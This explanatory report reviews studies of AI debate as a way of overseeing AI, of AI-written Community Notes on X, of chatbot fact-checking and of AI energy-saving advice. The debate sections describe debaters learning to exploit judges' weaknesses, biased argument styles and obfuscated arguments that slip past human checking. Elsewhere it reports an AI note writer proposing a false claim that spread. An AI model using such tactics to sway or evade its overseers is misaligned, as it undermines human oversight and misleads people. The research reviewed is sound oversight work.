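The largest gains came from pooling several people's verdicts. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the voter's stated confidence, so that one person who is 90% confident outvotes two who are 40% confident, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both). Weighting can help if confident people are more often right, and after the debates they were. Across the debate and deliberation sessions, people were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. But the two voting methods ended less than three points apart, so weighting cannot explain most of the gain.

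These votes were calculated afterwards from answers that people had given separately or before talking to each other. In groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking it over. For a town council, this would suggest reading both sides and voting before discussion, although a council also needs discussion for reasons other than accuracy.

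Experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that discussion among AI judges can spread errors. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up right answers in 16.5% of cases but wrong answers in only 8.6%. In panels that mixed different models and gave them different personas, judges in the minority gave up right answers in 11.1% of cases and wrong answers in 27.8%, and accuracy rose during discussion from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they cannot say which made the difference.

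### Can an AI take the judge's place?

Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected from the start that AI systems would learn to predict human verdicts and judge most debates themselves. The evidence on whether debate helps AI judges is mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance.

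Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Their human judges knew little about the topics, but the AI judges had probably been trained on the relevant facts and so had less to gain. This would also explain the early successes with hidden texts. Before any debate, several of the AI judges were already right about 85% of the time, well above the break-even point of 70%, though on different questions from those in the COVID-19 experiment.

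Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. One AI wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second AI agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker third AI decided whether the solution was correct. Each debater chose its own position. Adding the second AI improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, compared with letting only the first AI defend its work. The judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected correct ones about as often as before.

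In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, if the critic claimed that a certain input would break a program, the judge could work through that input. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any of them, and a single independent critique provided nearly all the benefit. If that also holds for people, they could get most of the benefit of a debate by reading one answer and one set of objections, which would take much less time.

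### When the better argument is wrong

Debate rewards whatever persuades the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much an argument's style can move a verdict when the evidence stays the same. They had 369 people each read a debate between two AIs about a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style designed to exploit a common bias in human judgement. On average, these styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

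Afterwards, only 30% of the judges correctly identified which side's argument was slanted. Of those who did, 48% had sided with it, compared with 63% of the others. The researchers had kept only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average slanted argument would probably have less effect. However, an AI trained to win debates could learn which styles work. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of such training, with mixed results. In one, debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge even as accuracy in mathematics rose. In the other, training by debate made AI systems less likely to earn rewards without doing the task properly.

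The order of speaking mattered more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The effect of order is easier to deal with than the effect of style. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, both debaters wrote each round without seeing what the other had written for it, and half the transcripts showed them in the opposite order. This stops the order from favoring either side over many debates, but it can still sway a person who reads only one.

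Liu and colleagues also found that judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Better judges may simply have been more likely to focus on evidence, so this doesn't show that telling people to do so would help. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists, which have made verdicts more consistent among courtroom judges.

A different problem arises when an argument is too complex for anyone to check. In the prime-number example, the honest debater can always tell which half of the range contains the error. But if a proof with hundreds of steps reaches a false conclusion, the honest debater may be sure that something is wrong but unable to find the faulty step without an enormous amount of work. The judge then sees a detailed argument on one side and a vague objection on the other. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.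 *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, argues that debate could make AI systems honest, but its argument depends on an assumption about obfuscated arguments.

Part of the reply is mathematical. The original theory let the honest debater use an amount of computation that grows exponentially, meaning it can double with each small increase in the size of the problem, and no real system could keep up. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the honest debater can always win with work that grows much more slowly, as a fixed power of the problem's size, even if the dishonest debater does exponentially more. In 2025 the same researchers proposed another version to address obfuscated arguments. These results show that a well-designed procedure need not favour whoever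 can produce more complications, but they apply to problems that break down into formal steps and don't show that people would follow the resulting debates.

### Settling the dispute before it reaches the judge

Another response is to stop asking the judge to pick a winner. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from human mediation. Two AIs that disagree read each other's arguments and try to name the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. For instance, two AIs that recommend different doses of a drug might find that one read the patient's weight in pounds and the other in kilograms. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and they repeat this until they agree, for at most five turns. The judge then has one agreed answer to check, or at worst one narrow point of dispute.

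Jiang and colleagues tried this on 620 expert-level questions where two AIs had disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, which were weaker AI models, reached the correct answer 62.1% of the time with the collaborative method and 49.2% of the time after a debate. Tossing a coin to choose between the two original answers would have scored 50%, so debate did not help these judges choose. With stronger judges, though, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

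The judges contributed very little to the collaborative result. The two AIs ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their agreed answer almost every time. They agreed on the wrong answer for roughly a third of the questions. The better of the two AIs, answering alone, would have been right 64.6% of the time. The method also assumes that both AIs are trying to find the truth, whereas debate was meant to work even when one of them is lying. A person given the agreed answer might reasonably find it reassuring, and would have no way to tell whether one AI had talked the other out of the right answer.

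Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the person more to do. They use only one AI and ask how much someone can establish by checking small parts of its answer. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Without needing to know how the AI reached its answer, the person makes a series of small checks, rejects the answer if any check fails, and accepts it once enough have passed.

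Suppose an AI draws up a conference timetable and says it has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and checks one at random against the records. Because the choice is random, the AI cannot steer the organiser towards only the parts that work. If one of 200 requirements is broken, each check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. The organiser would need about 600 random checks to be 95% sure of catching the clash, three times as many as checking the whole list once. If 20 requirements were broken, 29 checks would be enough. Random checking therefore saves work when a false answer is wrong in many places, but not when it has a single flaw.

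Some tasks have tests that are likely to catch any error. For example, if someone multiplies two large matrices (grids of numbers) and gets the wrong answer, a standard random test will catch the error at least half the time. A wrong answer therefore passes five such tests at most 1 time in 32, or about 3%. The test also takes much less work than the multiplication. Zhang and colleagues then allow for slips by the person and inadequate replies by the AI. At the error rates they assume, someone who runs five tests accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time. Someone who spends the same effort redoing the whole multiplication could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, because a slip is more likely in one long calculation.

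Each extra check makes it harder for a wrong answer to get through, but also gives the person another chance to reject a right one by mistake. Tired reviewers make more mistakes, so further checking can eventually do more harm than good. The advantage of small checks also depends on the figures that Zhang and colleagues assumed. When they halved the assumed difficulty of redoing the multiplication, redoing it also met both of their accuracy targets. No people took part in the research, and in simulations where one AI questioned another, the answers that survived questioning were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

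For many public questions, nobody has a test with known odds of exposing an error. A resident can ask an AI a dozen follow-up questions about whether a mask rule reduced infections, and may learn a lot from the replies. But no one can calculate how likely those questions are to expose a false account, so a dozen satisfactory answers don't justify any particular level of confidence.

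## How well does AI fact-checking work on a live social network?

When nobody has a test that would expose a false claim, one alternative is to have people who disagree with each other judge it. Community Notes, on the social network X, works this way. Users write short corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections, and X displays a correction only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. The system started in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) notes that Meta has since dropped its own fact-checking and built a similar program.

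AI systems now write many of the notes, and users can skip the notes and ask a chatbot whether a post is true.

### How X decides which notes to show

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm, first set out in *Birdwatch* (2022), then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

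- μ is the general level of ratings across the whole system.
- i_u is the rater's leniency, meaning how readily that person calls any note helpful.
- i_n is the note's general helpfulness.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm infers which side a rater is on from who agrees with whom. Only i_n, the note's general helpfulness score, determines what happens to the note. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note appears under the post if i_n is at least 0.40 and is marked as not helpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Notes with scores in between keep the status "needs more ratings".

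As a simplified example, suppose 90 left-leaning people (viewpoint −1) and 10 right-leaning people (viewpoint +1) rate two notes. They are all equally lenient (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.3.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| All raters who find it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint (f_n) | −0.5 | 0 |
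| General helpfulness (i_n) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Result | stays hidden | appears |

For note A, the formula has to produce 1 for the left and 0 for the right, which it does with 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Viewpoint accounts for the split, so the note gets little credit for its 90% support. Note B has fewer supporters, but both sides like it equally, so viewpoint doesn't explain its support and the note gets the credit.

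The real algorithm also penalizes large values, which the example leaves out. The penalty is five times heavier on general helpfulness than on viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes agreement to shared politics where it can. The penalty also stays fixed while the evidence grows with each rating. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out, notes with few ratings therefore get scores closer to zero, and a good note that few people have rated usually stays hidden.

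### How AI writers joined

X announced AI note writers in July 2025 with the words "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge" (The Week, *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025). X admitted the first AI writer that September. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works.

Outside developers can build an AI writer, but it must pass a trial before raters see its notes. X checks the writer's 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. A third check uses a model trained on past ratings to predict whether people will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to publish notes and 19 were still active in June 2026.

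Each AI writer then gets a daily quota based on its record. X subtracts the number of notes that raters rejected from the number it displayed, and divides by the total. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500. AI writers receive lists of posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking the chatbot Grok whether the post is true. Raters see that a note is labeled as AI-written. The AI has no vote, and X applies the same formula to the ratings as for any other note. X is also piloting collaborative notes, in which an AI writes a draft and human contributors rate it (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

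The largest AI writer by far is X's own Community Writer, which runs on versions of Grok. From 2 to 29 June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. Of the posts that had a visible note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people.

These figures come from Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, and are describing their own product. They have published the writer's code, and the notes and ratings are public, so outsiders can check the counts. The interpretation is more open to question. For example, the Community Writer uses so few ratings partly because it deletes its own notes when they seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. On each of the four main lists it works from, only 8% to 11% of the posts it wrote notes for ended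 up with a visible note.

Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that human contributors saw the AI's note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. Some of them might have written one if the AI had not done so first. The number of notes X displays each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined, which suggests that AI has added notes and not just replaced human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the US think tank R Street Institute, found that people kept writing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month until March 2026.

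In the seven months to March 2026, AI wrote 7.4% of notes and 13.9% of visible ones. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. The R Street Institute warns that a handful of operators could introduce a consistent slant. The formula gives some protection because it holds back notes that one side rejects. But it doesn't affect which posts a writer chooses to correct, so a writer could correct one party's mistakes more often than the other's using only accurate notes that both sides find helpful.

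### An outside evaluation

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested an AI note writer they had built. They are researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and do not work for X, although they had earlier written a paper with members of the Community Notes team, whom they thank for discussions. A version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note. It dropped 29% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone and about 7% for lack of evidence. For the rest, it wrote a note of fewer than 280 characters with at least one link.

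Between November 2025 and January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. They grouped the raters by the viewpoint X's algorithm had inferred, which closely follows political leaning.

| Average share of ratings that were "helpful" | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
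| Left-leaning raters | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral raters | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning raters | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups preferred the AI's notes to the human ones, though the gap was smallest on the right. Many of these raters saw only one kind of note, so a stricter comparison uses people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. They gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of these comparisons, preferred the AI's note in 15.8%, and preferred the human note in 13.2%, which is a small advantage for the AI.

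X displayed a smaller share of the AI's notes (13.1%) than of the human ones (18.0%). An AI writer has to wait until enough users have flagged a post, whereas people can write as soon as they see it. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Human notes also collected more ratings (a median of 51, compared with 22 for the AI's), which count in a note's favor under the formula. Among AI and human notes written within an hour of each other, the display rates were almost equal, at 21.6% for AI and 22.8% for people, but only 190 AI notes met that condition.

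X's own AI note writer has since become much faster. By June 2026, when it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time. But raters still need time to respond. The R Street Institute found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to get a verdict, compared with 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

The AI's main weakness was judging whether a post needed correcting. When raters found fault with a note, they said it was unnecessary 36.6% of the time for AI notes and 25.7% for human notes. The AI had often taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally. The R Street Institute describes an AI note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, under a post that was only joking about the character. Li and Bakker's AI writer also had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, because it lacked the specialised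 tools to detect fake images.

### Is a helpful note a true one?

The formula measures whether people with different views find a note helpful, so none of these figures shows how often the AI's notes are true. The formula may hide a true note that one side dislikes, or display a false one that both sides find plausible.

X's Community Writer aims for notes that raters find helpful rather than notes that are accurate, so its training favours the popular note if the two ever differ. Its developers trained one of its two writing models on what people had previously found helpful. A separate model blocks drafts that it predicts raters won't approve of, and another decides which notes to delete as ratings come in. Accuracy still matters, because the writer must research the post and cite sources, can decline to write if it finds too little evidence, and faces raters who may notice mistakes.

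In Li and Bakker's results, raters who criticised the AI's notes were less likely than critics of human notes to call them biased (15.4% against 22.3%) or to complain about missing or unreliable sources (21.8% against 26.5%). The two groups were about equally likely to call the notes incorrect (24.0% for AI notes against 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could be chance). The AI's advantage seems to come largely from neutral wording and better sources. Both are useful to readers, but a neutral, well-sourced note can still be wrong.

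The best direct evidence on accuracy is about older notes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that in another study, notes agreed with professional fact-checkers far more often than not. Both findings are encouraging for the rating system, but the vaccine notes predate AI writers and cover a subject with many authoritative sources. Neither Miller and colleagues nor Li and Bakker had experts check the AI's notes.

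Raters catch some errors. Columbia Journalism Review reported that in autumn 2025 they did not approve an AI note stating that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, or another describing him as a private citizen. But contributors can see drafts before raters approve them, so errors can still spread. In October 2025, after the television channel MSNBC posted a video of a large protest in Boston, an AI writer with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note wrongly saying that the video was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. The same bot contributed the most notes to the system that autumn, 1,143 in about eleven weeks, according to Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*.

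A visible note reduces sharing. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which spread fell by an average of 62% and authors became more likely to delete their posts. The effect on the whole network is much smaller, because most notes never appear and the rest appear late. *Needs More Ratings* reports that X never displays a note on 91% of the posts for which someone has proposed one. Historically, notes have also appeared only after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. If reposts follow the same timing, a 46% cut in the remaining fifth would prevent only about 9% of all reposts.

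More AI-written notes can't solve this alone, because notes need ratings and too few people are willing to give them. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X will display it, and in June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a decision had fewer. Others had plenty of ratings, but almost all the support came from one side. Raters also spend time on unnecessary AI notes. The R Street Institute counted 277,282 ratings that dismissed an AI note as not needed, and estimated that they took volunteers about 6,900 hours.

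The R Street Institute also calculated that if 7,040 neglected AI notes got enough ratings for a verdict, X would display about 6,200 of them, roughly doubling the number of visible AI notes at the time. This is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that neglected notes are as good as those that reached a verdict. People may skip a note because they don't find it useful.

X also does not display notes that say a post is accurate, so people who doubt a true post get no reassurance from the system. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Contributors had written 2,981 notes supporting these posts, but X showed none of them to the posts' readers. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. If those verdicts are correct, this suggests that the posts people doubt are often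 accurate.

### Asking the chatbot directly

Anyone on X can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and usually get a public answer within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok gave about 30 answers for every post that had a visible note.

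A chatbot's answers reach far fewer people than a note shown under the post to everyone who sees it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025 and found that the chatbot's replies seldom reached anyone beyond the person who had asked. A chatbot can therefore correct that person while many others who saw the post go on believing it.

The accuracy of AI fact-checking depends heavily on the model and the claims. Berger and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues with ChatGPT 3.5, a much earlier model. It recognised 90% of false political headlines but only 15% of true ones. It was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and called the other 20% false. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), chatbots based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web correctly judged 80% to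 91% of headlines, true and false alike. But the false headlines came from fact-checking websites, and the chatbots were told to consult such sites where possible, so they could often look up an existing verdict.

Posts that people ask about on X are harder. For a sample of 100 posts, *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Grok's verdicts agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, so a chatbot that disagreed with one of them was not necessarily wrong. In a later version of the research, described by Wack and Warren, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of verdicts, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). A single verdict on these posts, whether from the chatbot or a professional, is therefore weak evidence.

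Chatbots disagree with each other too. When Grok and Perplexity both rated a post in 2025, they gave the same verdict 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called it true and the other false. Wack and Warren had Perplexity recheck a sample of posts that Grok had rated. Among the posts it could resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the second leaves out claims that Perplexity could not settle. Asking a second chatbot is an easy way to find out that a claim is disputed, but agreement between the two is less informative, since different models often make the same mistakes.

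Breaking news is especially difficult to fact-check. Grok gave users inaccurate and contradictory answers during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran (Chopra, 2025, *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*). Grok also gives users little help in checking its answers. In early 2026, only 30.4% of them named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest gave no evidence.

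### What a wrong verdict does

He and colleagues measured what happens when the chatbot makes a mistake. In two experiments, 705 people in the United States rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and then rated it again. In the first experiment everyone used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, and in the second they chose one.

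| Average change in trust (first experiment, second experiment) | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.96, −1.02 |
| False headlines | −0.78, −0.85 | +0.45, +0.27 |

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict from the chatbot changed people's trust in the headline about as much as a correct one. People resisted somewhat more when the chatbot called a false headline true, but their trust in the headline still rose. A verdict of "unverifiable" tended to lower trust in both true and false headlines.

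By a rough calculation from these figures, a chatbot that always gave a verdict in the first experiment would have raised average trust in true headlines if it was right more than about 51% of the time. The chatbots in the experiment were well above that threshold, so they helped people on average. ChatGPT 3.5, which called more true headlines false than true, would have been below it.

The chatbot's politics made little difference to how much people believed it. Trust in true headlines rose slightly less when both the headline and the chatbot were far from the person's own views, but false headlines showed no such pattern. When they had the choice, most people picked a chatbot on their own side (88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives). Renault and colleagues found a similar division on X, where people who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans and people who asked Perplexity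 were more likely to be Democrats. In their experiment with 1,592 people, fact-checks by both chatbots made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, and they did not when they knew the source was Perplexity.

For a group, it also matters whether different people get the same wrong answer. In a study by He and colleagues, the chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts on the same headline. If a hundred people check a true story with a chatbot that wrongly calls it false, nearly all will get the same verdict, and comparing answers won't reveal the error.

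## Can AI show people their environmental impact, and do they act on it?

AI systems can now use a family's own figures to estimate how a heat pump would change its energy bill and emissions, which a fact-checker can't look up. They can also explain the result and suggest what to change. This helps the environment only if the estimate is roughly right and people act on it.

### How to estimate a footprint

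The basic calculation is a multiplication:

emissions = activity × emission factor

The activity is the amount people do or use, such as kilometres driven or kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity. The emission factor is the amount of greenhouse gas released per unit of that activity. If a household used 250 kWh last month on a grid that releases 0.5 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, its electricity caused 125 kg of emissions. On a grid that releases 0.1 kg per kWh, the same electricity would have caused 25 kg.

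The activity data and the emission factors behind a footprint can both be wrong. Electricity meters are almost exact, but an app that asks how far people drive or how often they eat beef relies on their memory. Emission factors are usually averages, and a grid's factor changes from hour to hour as power stations start and stop. Estimating a saving also requires a guess about what someone would otherwise have done. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) points out that an electric car cuts emissions for someone who would have bought a petrol car, but not for someone who would have walked or cycled.

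The household's use of AI shows how much an estimate can depend on the factor. Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *GPTFOOTPRINT*, built a browser extension that counts a person's ChatGPT queries and multiplies them by 2.9 watt-hours (Wh) each. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, cite a later estimate of 0.42 Wh for a short query to GPT-4o. If the household sends 20 queries a day, its yearly total is 21 kWh with the first factor and 3 kWh with the second. The totals differ sevenfold even though the count of queries is exact. Even the higher total is only 0.7% of the 3,000 kWh the household uses in a year, so it could save more elsewhere.

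Outsiders can use the same multiplication to estimate a power station's emissions without the owner's help. Satellite images show the steam rising from cooling towers, and a model trained on plants with known output can estimate from the steam how much power another plant is generating. Multiplying that output by an emission factor for the plant's fuel gives an estimate of its emissions. Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups and companies, publishes estimates of this kind for individual sites. Satellites can detect large methane leaks more directly, because methane absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light. Such estimates are less exact than a good meter at the site, but governments and campaigners can compare them with the emissions that firms and states report themselves.

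### What people misjudge

People who name turning off the lights as their best way to save energy might not care much about the subject. Remshard and colleagues instead recruited 1,201 people in the United States from the group most alarmed about climate change and asked them to rank 14 actions by how much each reduces a person's emissions.

People who had received no help placed actions an average of 4.26 places from their correct positions. A random order would be off by about 4.6 places on average, so these people knew little about the correct order despite their concern about the climate. Across the whole study, people did better when rating each action's effect as small, moderate or large, getting about nine of the 14 right.

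Utilities and researchers gave people feedback on their energy use long before chatbots existed. A home energy report, for example, shows a household its recent consumption, often next to that of similar homes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, describe the effects of such information as often modest and inconsistent. In one Chinese trial they cite, adding comparisons with other people and figures on costs or environmental benefits raised electricity savings by 6.1 to 13.9 percentage points over feedback alone. In another trial, adding individual reports on shower use to a live display saved a further 0.23 kWh and 3.8 litres per shower. In several other trials, adding information produced little or no gain.

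In one of these earlier trials, households that saw images of heat escaping from their home cut gas use by 8.1% for every $100 of estimated savings, compared with 1.3% for households that got a traditional energy report. This suggests that what had been missing was a way to show people where to start, such as a window frame that is losing heat, as well as how much energy they use.

### A trial in Beijing dormitories

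Li and colleagues tested whether an AI could supply that next step. They recruited 233 students at Tsinghua University in Beijing, at most one per dormitory room, and recorded their electricity and hot-water use for four weeks. From December 2024 to January 2025, a chatbot on the messaging app WeChat then sent each student five weekly messages. The researchers assigned the students at random to three groups:

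- 77 received a link to a text report on their recent use, with a comparison to similar students.
- 78 received the same report as an image in the chat.
- 78 received the image report plus advice written by an LLM.

The system based its advice on each student's profile, recent consumption, past suggestions and replies. It searched a library of tips drawn from 3,219 public documents, generated others, and chose those that seemed feasible and likely to save the most. Each message suggested an action, placed it in a familiar situation such as an evening shower, and gave the likely saving in everyday terms. A researcher checked every suggestion for safety before it went out.

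| Average during the five weeks | Text report | Image report | Image report and AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per room per day | 2.58 kWh | 2.53 kWh | 2.03 kWh |
| Electricity saved since the first four weeks | 14.1% | 16.0% | 32.4% |
| Hot water per person per day | 34.7 litres | 32.1 litres | 31.1 litres |
| Hot water saved since the first four weeks | 4.3% | 11.5% | 14.1% |

Rooms in the advice group used 0.56 kWh a day less than rooms in the text group (p = 0.014), but those groups differed in both format and advice. The image group is a better comparison for testing the advice alone, and rooms in the advice group used 0.49 kWh a day less than rooms in that group (p = 0.023). Changing the format from text to image made no clear difference to electricity use (0.07 kWh, p = 0.793). Most of the advice group's advantage appeared by the second message and then held steady.

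The hot-water result is much weaker. The advice group used 3.6 litres a day less than the text group, which could be chance (p = 0.087). The image group used 2.6 litres less than the text group, though neither got advice. The advice group used only one litre less than the image group (p = 0.627). Li and colleagues suggest that a shorter or cooler shower means giving up comfort every time, while switching off an unused appliance means giving up almost nothing.

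A much smaller study also suggests that showing people their impact may not be enough to change their behavior. Graves and colleagues had nine students spend a week using their extension, which showed a running total of the energy and water used by the students' ChatGPT queries. All nine became more aware of their impact, and several felt guilty, but their total number of queries rose by 18.6%, partly because some had job applications or essays to write. A one-week study of nine people is too small to show whether the display had any effect.

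### How far does the result reach?

The Beijing trial measured consumption, which few studies of AI advice have done. But it was small and took place on one campus in one winter. After removing students with too many missing or implausible readings, Li and colleagues analysed 169 people for electricity and 166 for hot water. By a rough calculation from the p-value, the true effect of the advice on electricity could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 kWh a day. Small trials that find an effect also tend to overestimate it, which is a reason to be cautious about this trial's gain, since it is larger than most earlier ones.

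Students also entered their own readings, but large-scale cheating seems unlikely. Checks against weekly totals flagged fewer than 1% of the electricity entries they could test, and screenshots in a four-week pilot had shown no systematic errors, so the researchers stopped asking for them. However, nobody independently read the meters in the main trial, and students who got friendly weekly advice may have felt more pressure to report good results.

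Every group received feedback, so the trial cannot show the effect of feedback alone. The text group used 14.1% less electricity than before, but the weather and the students' routines also changed over those weeks. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because those changes affected all of them.

The trial also doesn't show that the advice had to come from an AI, because no group received a fixed list of good tips or a visit from a human adviser. The advice combined several features, so its effect may have come from the choice of action, the vivid comparisons, the weekly updating or the novelty. An AI's advantage would be adapting advice to thousands of people at little cost, but in the trial, serving one student for five weeks cost about $8 and saved about $2 in utility bills. Li and colleagues note that prices for running models have since fallen rapidly.

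The energy balance was far better. Generating the messages took an estimated 0.05 to 0.3 kWh per student, while the advice group saved about 20 kWh more per room than the text group. Even at the upper estimate, the saving was more than 60 times the electricity used. The estimate includes running the models but not training them, and it covers only one message a week with a measurable purpose, so it doesn't show that AI as a whole saves more energy than it uses.

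When people pool guesses, making each person more accurate can make the average less accurate. Electricity savings don't have this problem, because a building's use is the sum of what its rooms use. But Li and colleagues' models predicted larger savings among students who already had stronger environmental attitudes and more money to live on, so a city that offered such advice to everyone might save less than the trial suggests.

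### Good intentions after a conversation

Most research on AI and climate has measured what people believe or intend. In the experiment by Remshard and colleagues, some participants talked with a chatbot that had data on the effects of climate actions and on whether they owned a home or a car. Others talked with the same model without that data, searched the web without AI summaries, or did nothing. The conversations lasted about six minutes.

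People who had used the specialised chatbot ranked the 14 actions slightly more accurately. Their average error was 4.01 places, compared with 4.18 for web search, 4.23 for the ordinary chatbot and 4.26 for no help. The difference between the specialised chatbot and web search fell just short of statistical significance. The web search average was closer to the average for no help than to the specialised chatbot's, although Remshard and colleagues say web search improved knowledge too.

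The specialised chatbot also raised people's intention to take feasible, high-impact actions to 3.56 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.36 after a web search. Its advantage over no help was borderline (p = 0.051 after correction for multiple tests). Learning the right order didn't explain the increase, so the conversation must have motivated people in some other way (the next section discusses why talking to an AI persuades people). The conversation had no measurable effect on support for climate policies, which was already about 85 out of 100.

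Nobody checked whether these people later gave up a flight or bought a heat pump. Remshard and colleagues cite two studies of how long the effects of ChatGPT conversations on climate sceptics last. In one, about 36% of the effect remained after a month, and in the other, the effect had disappeared after two weeks.

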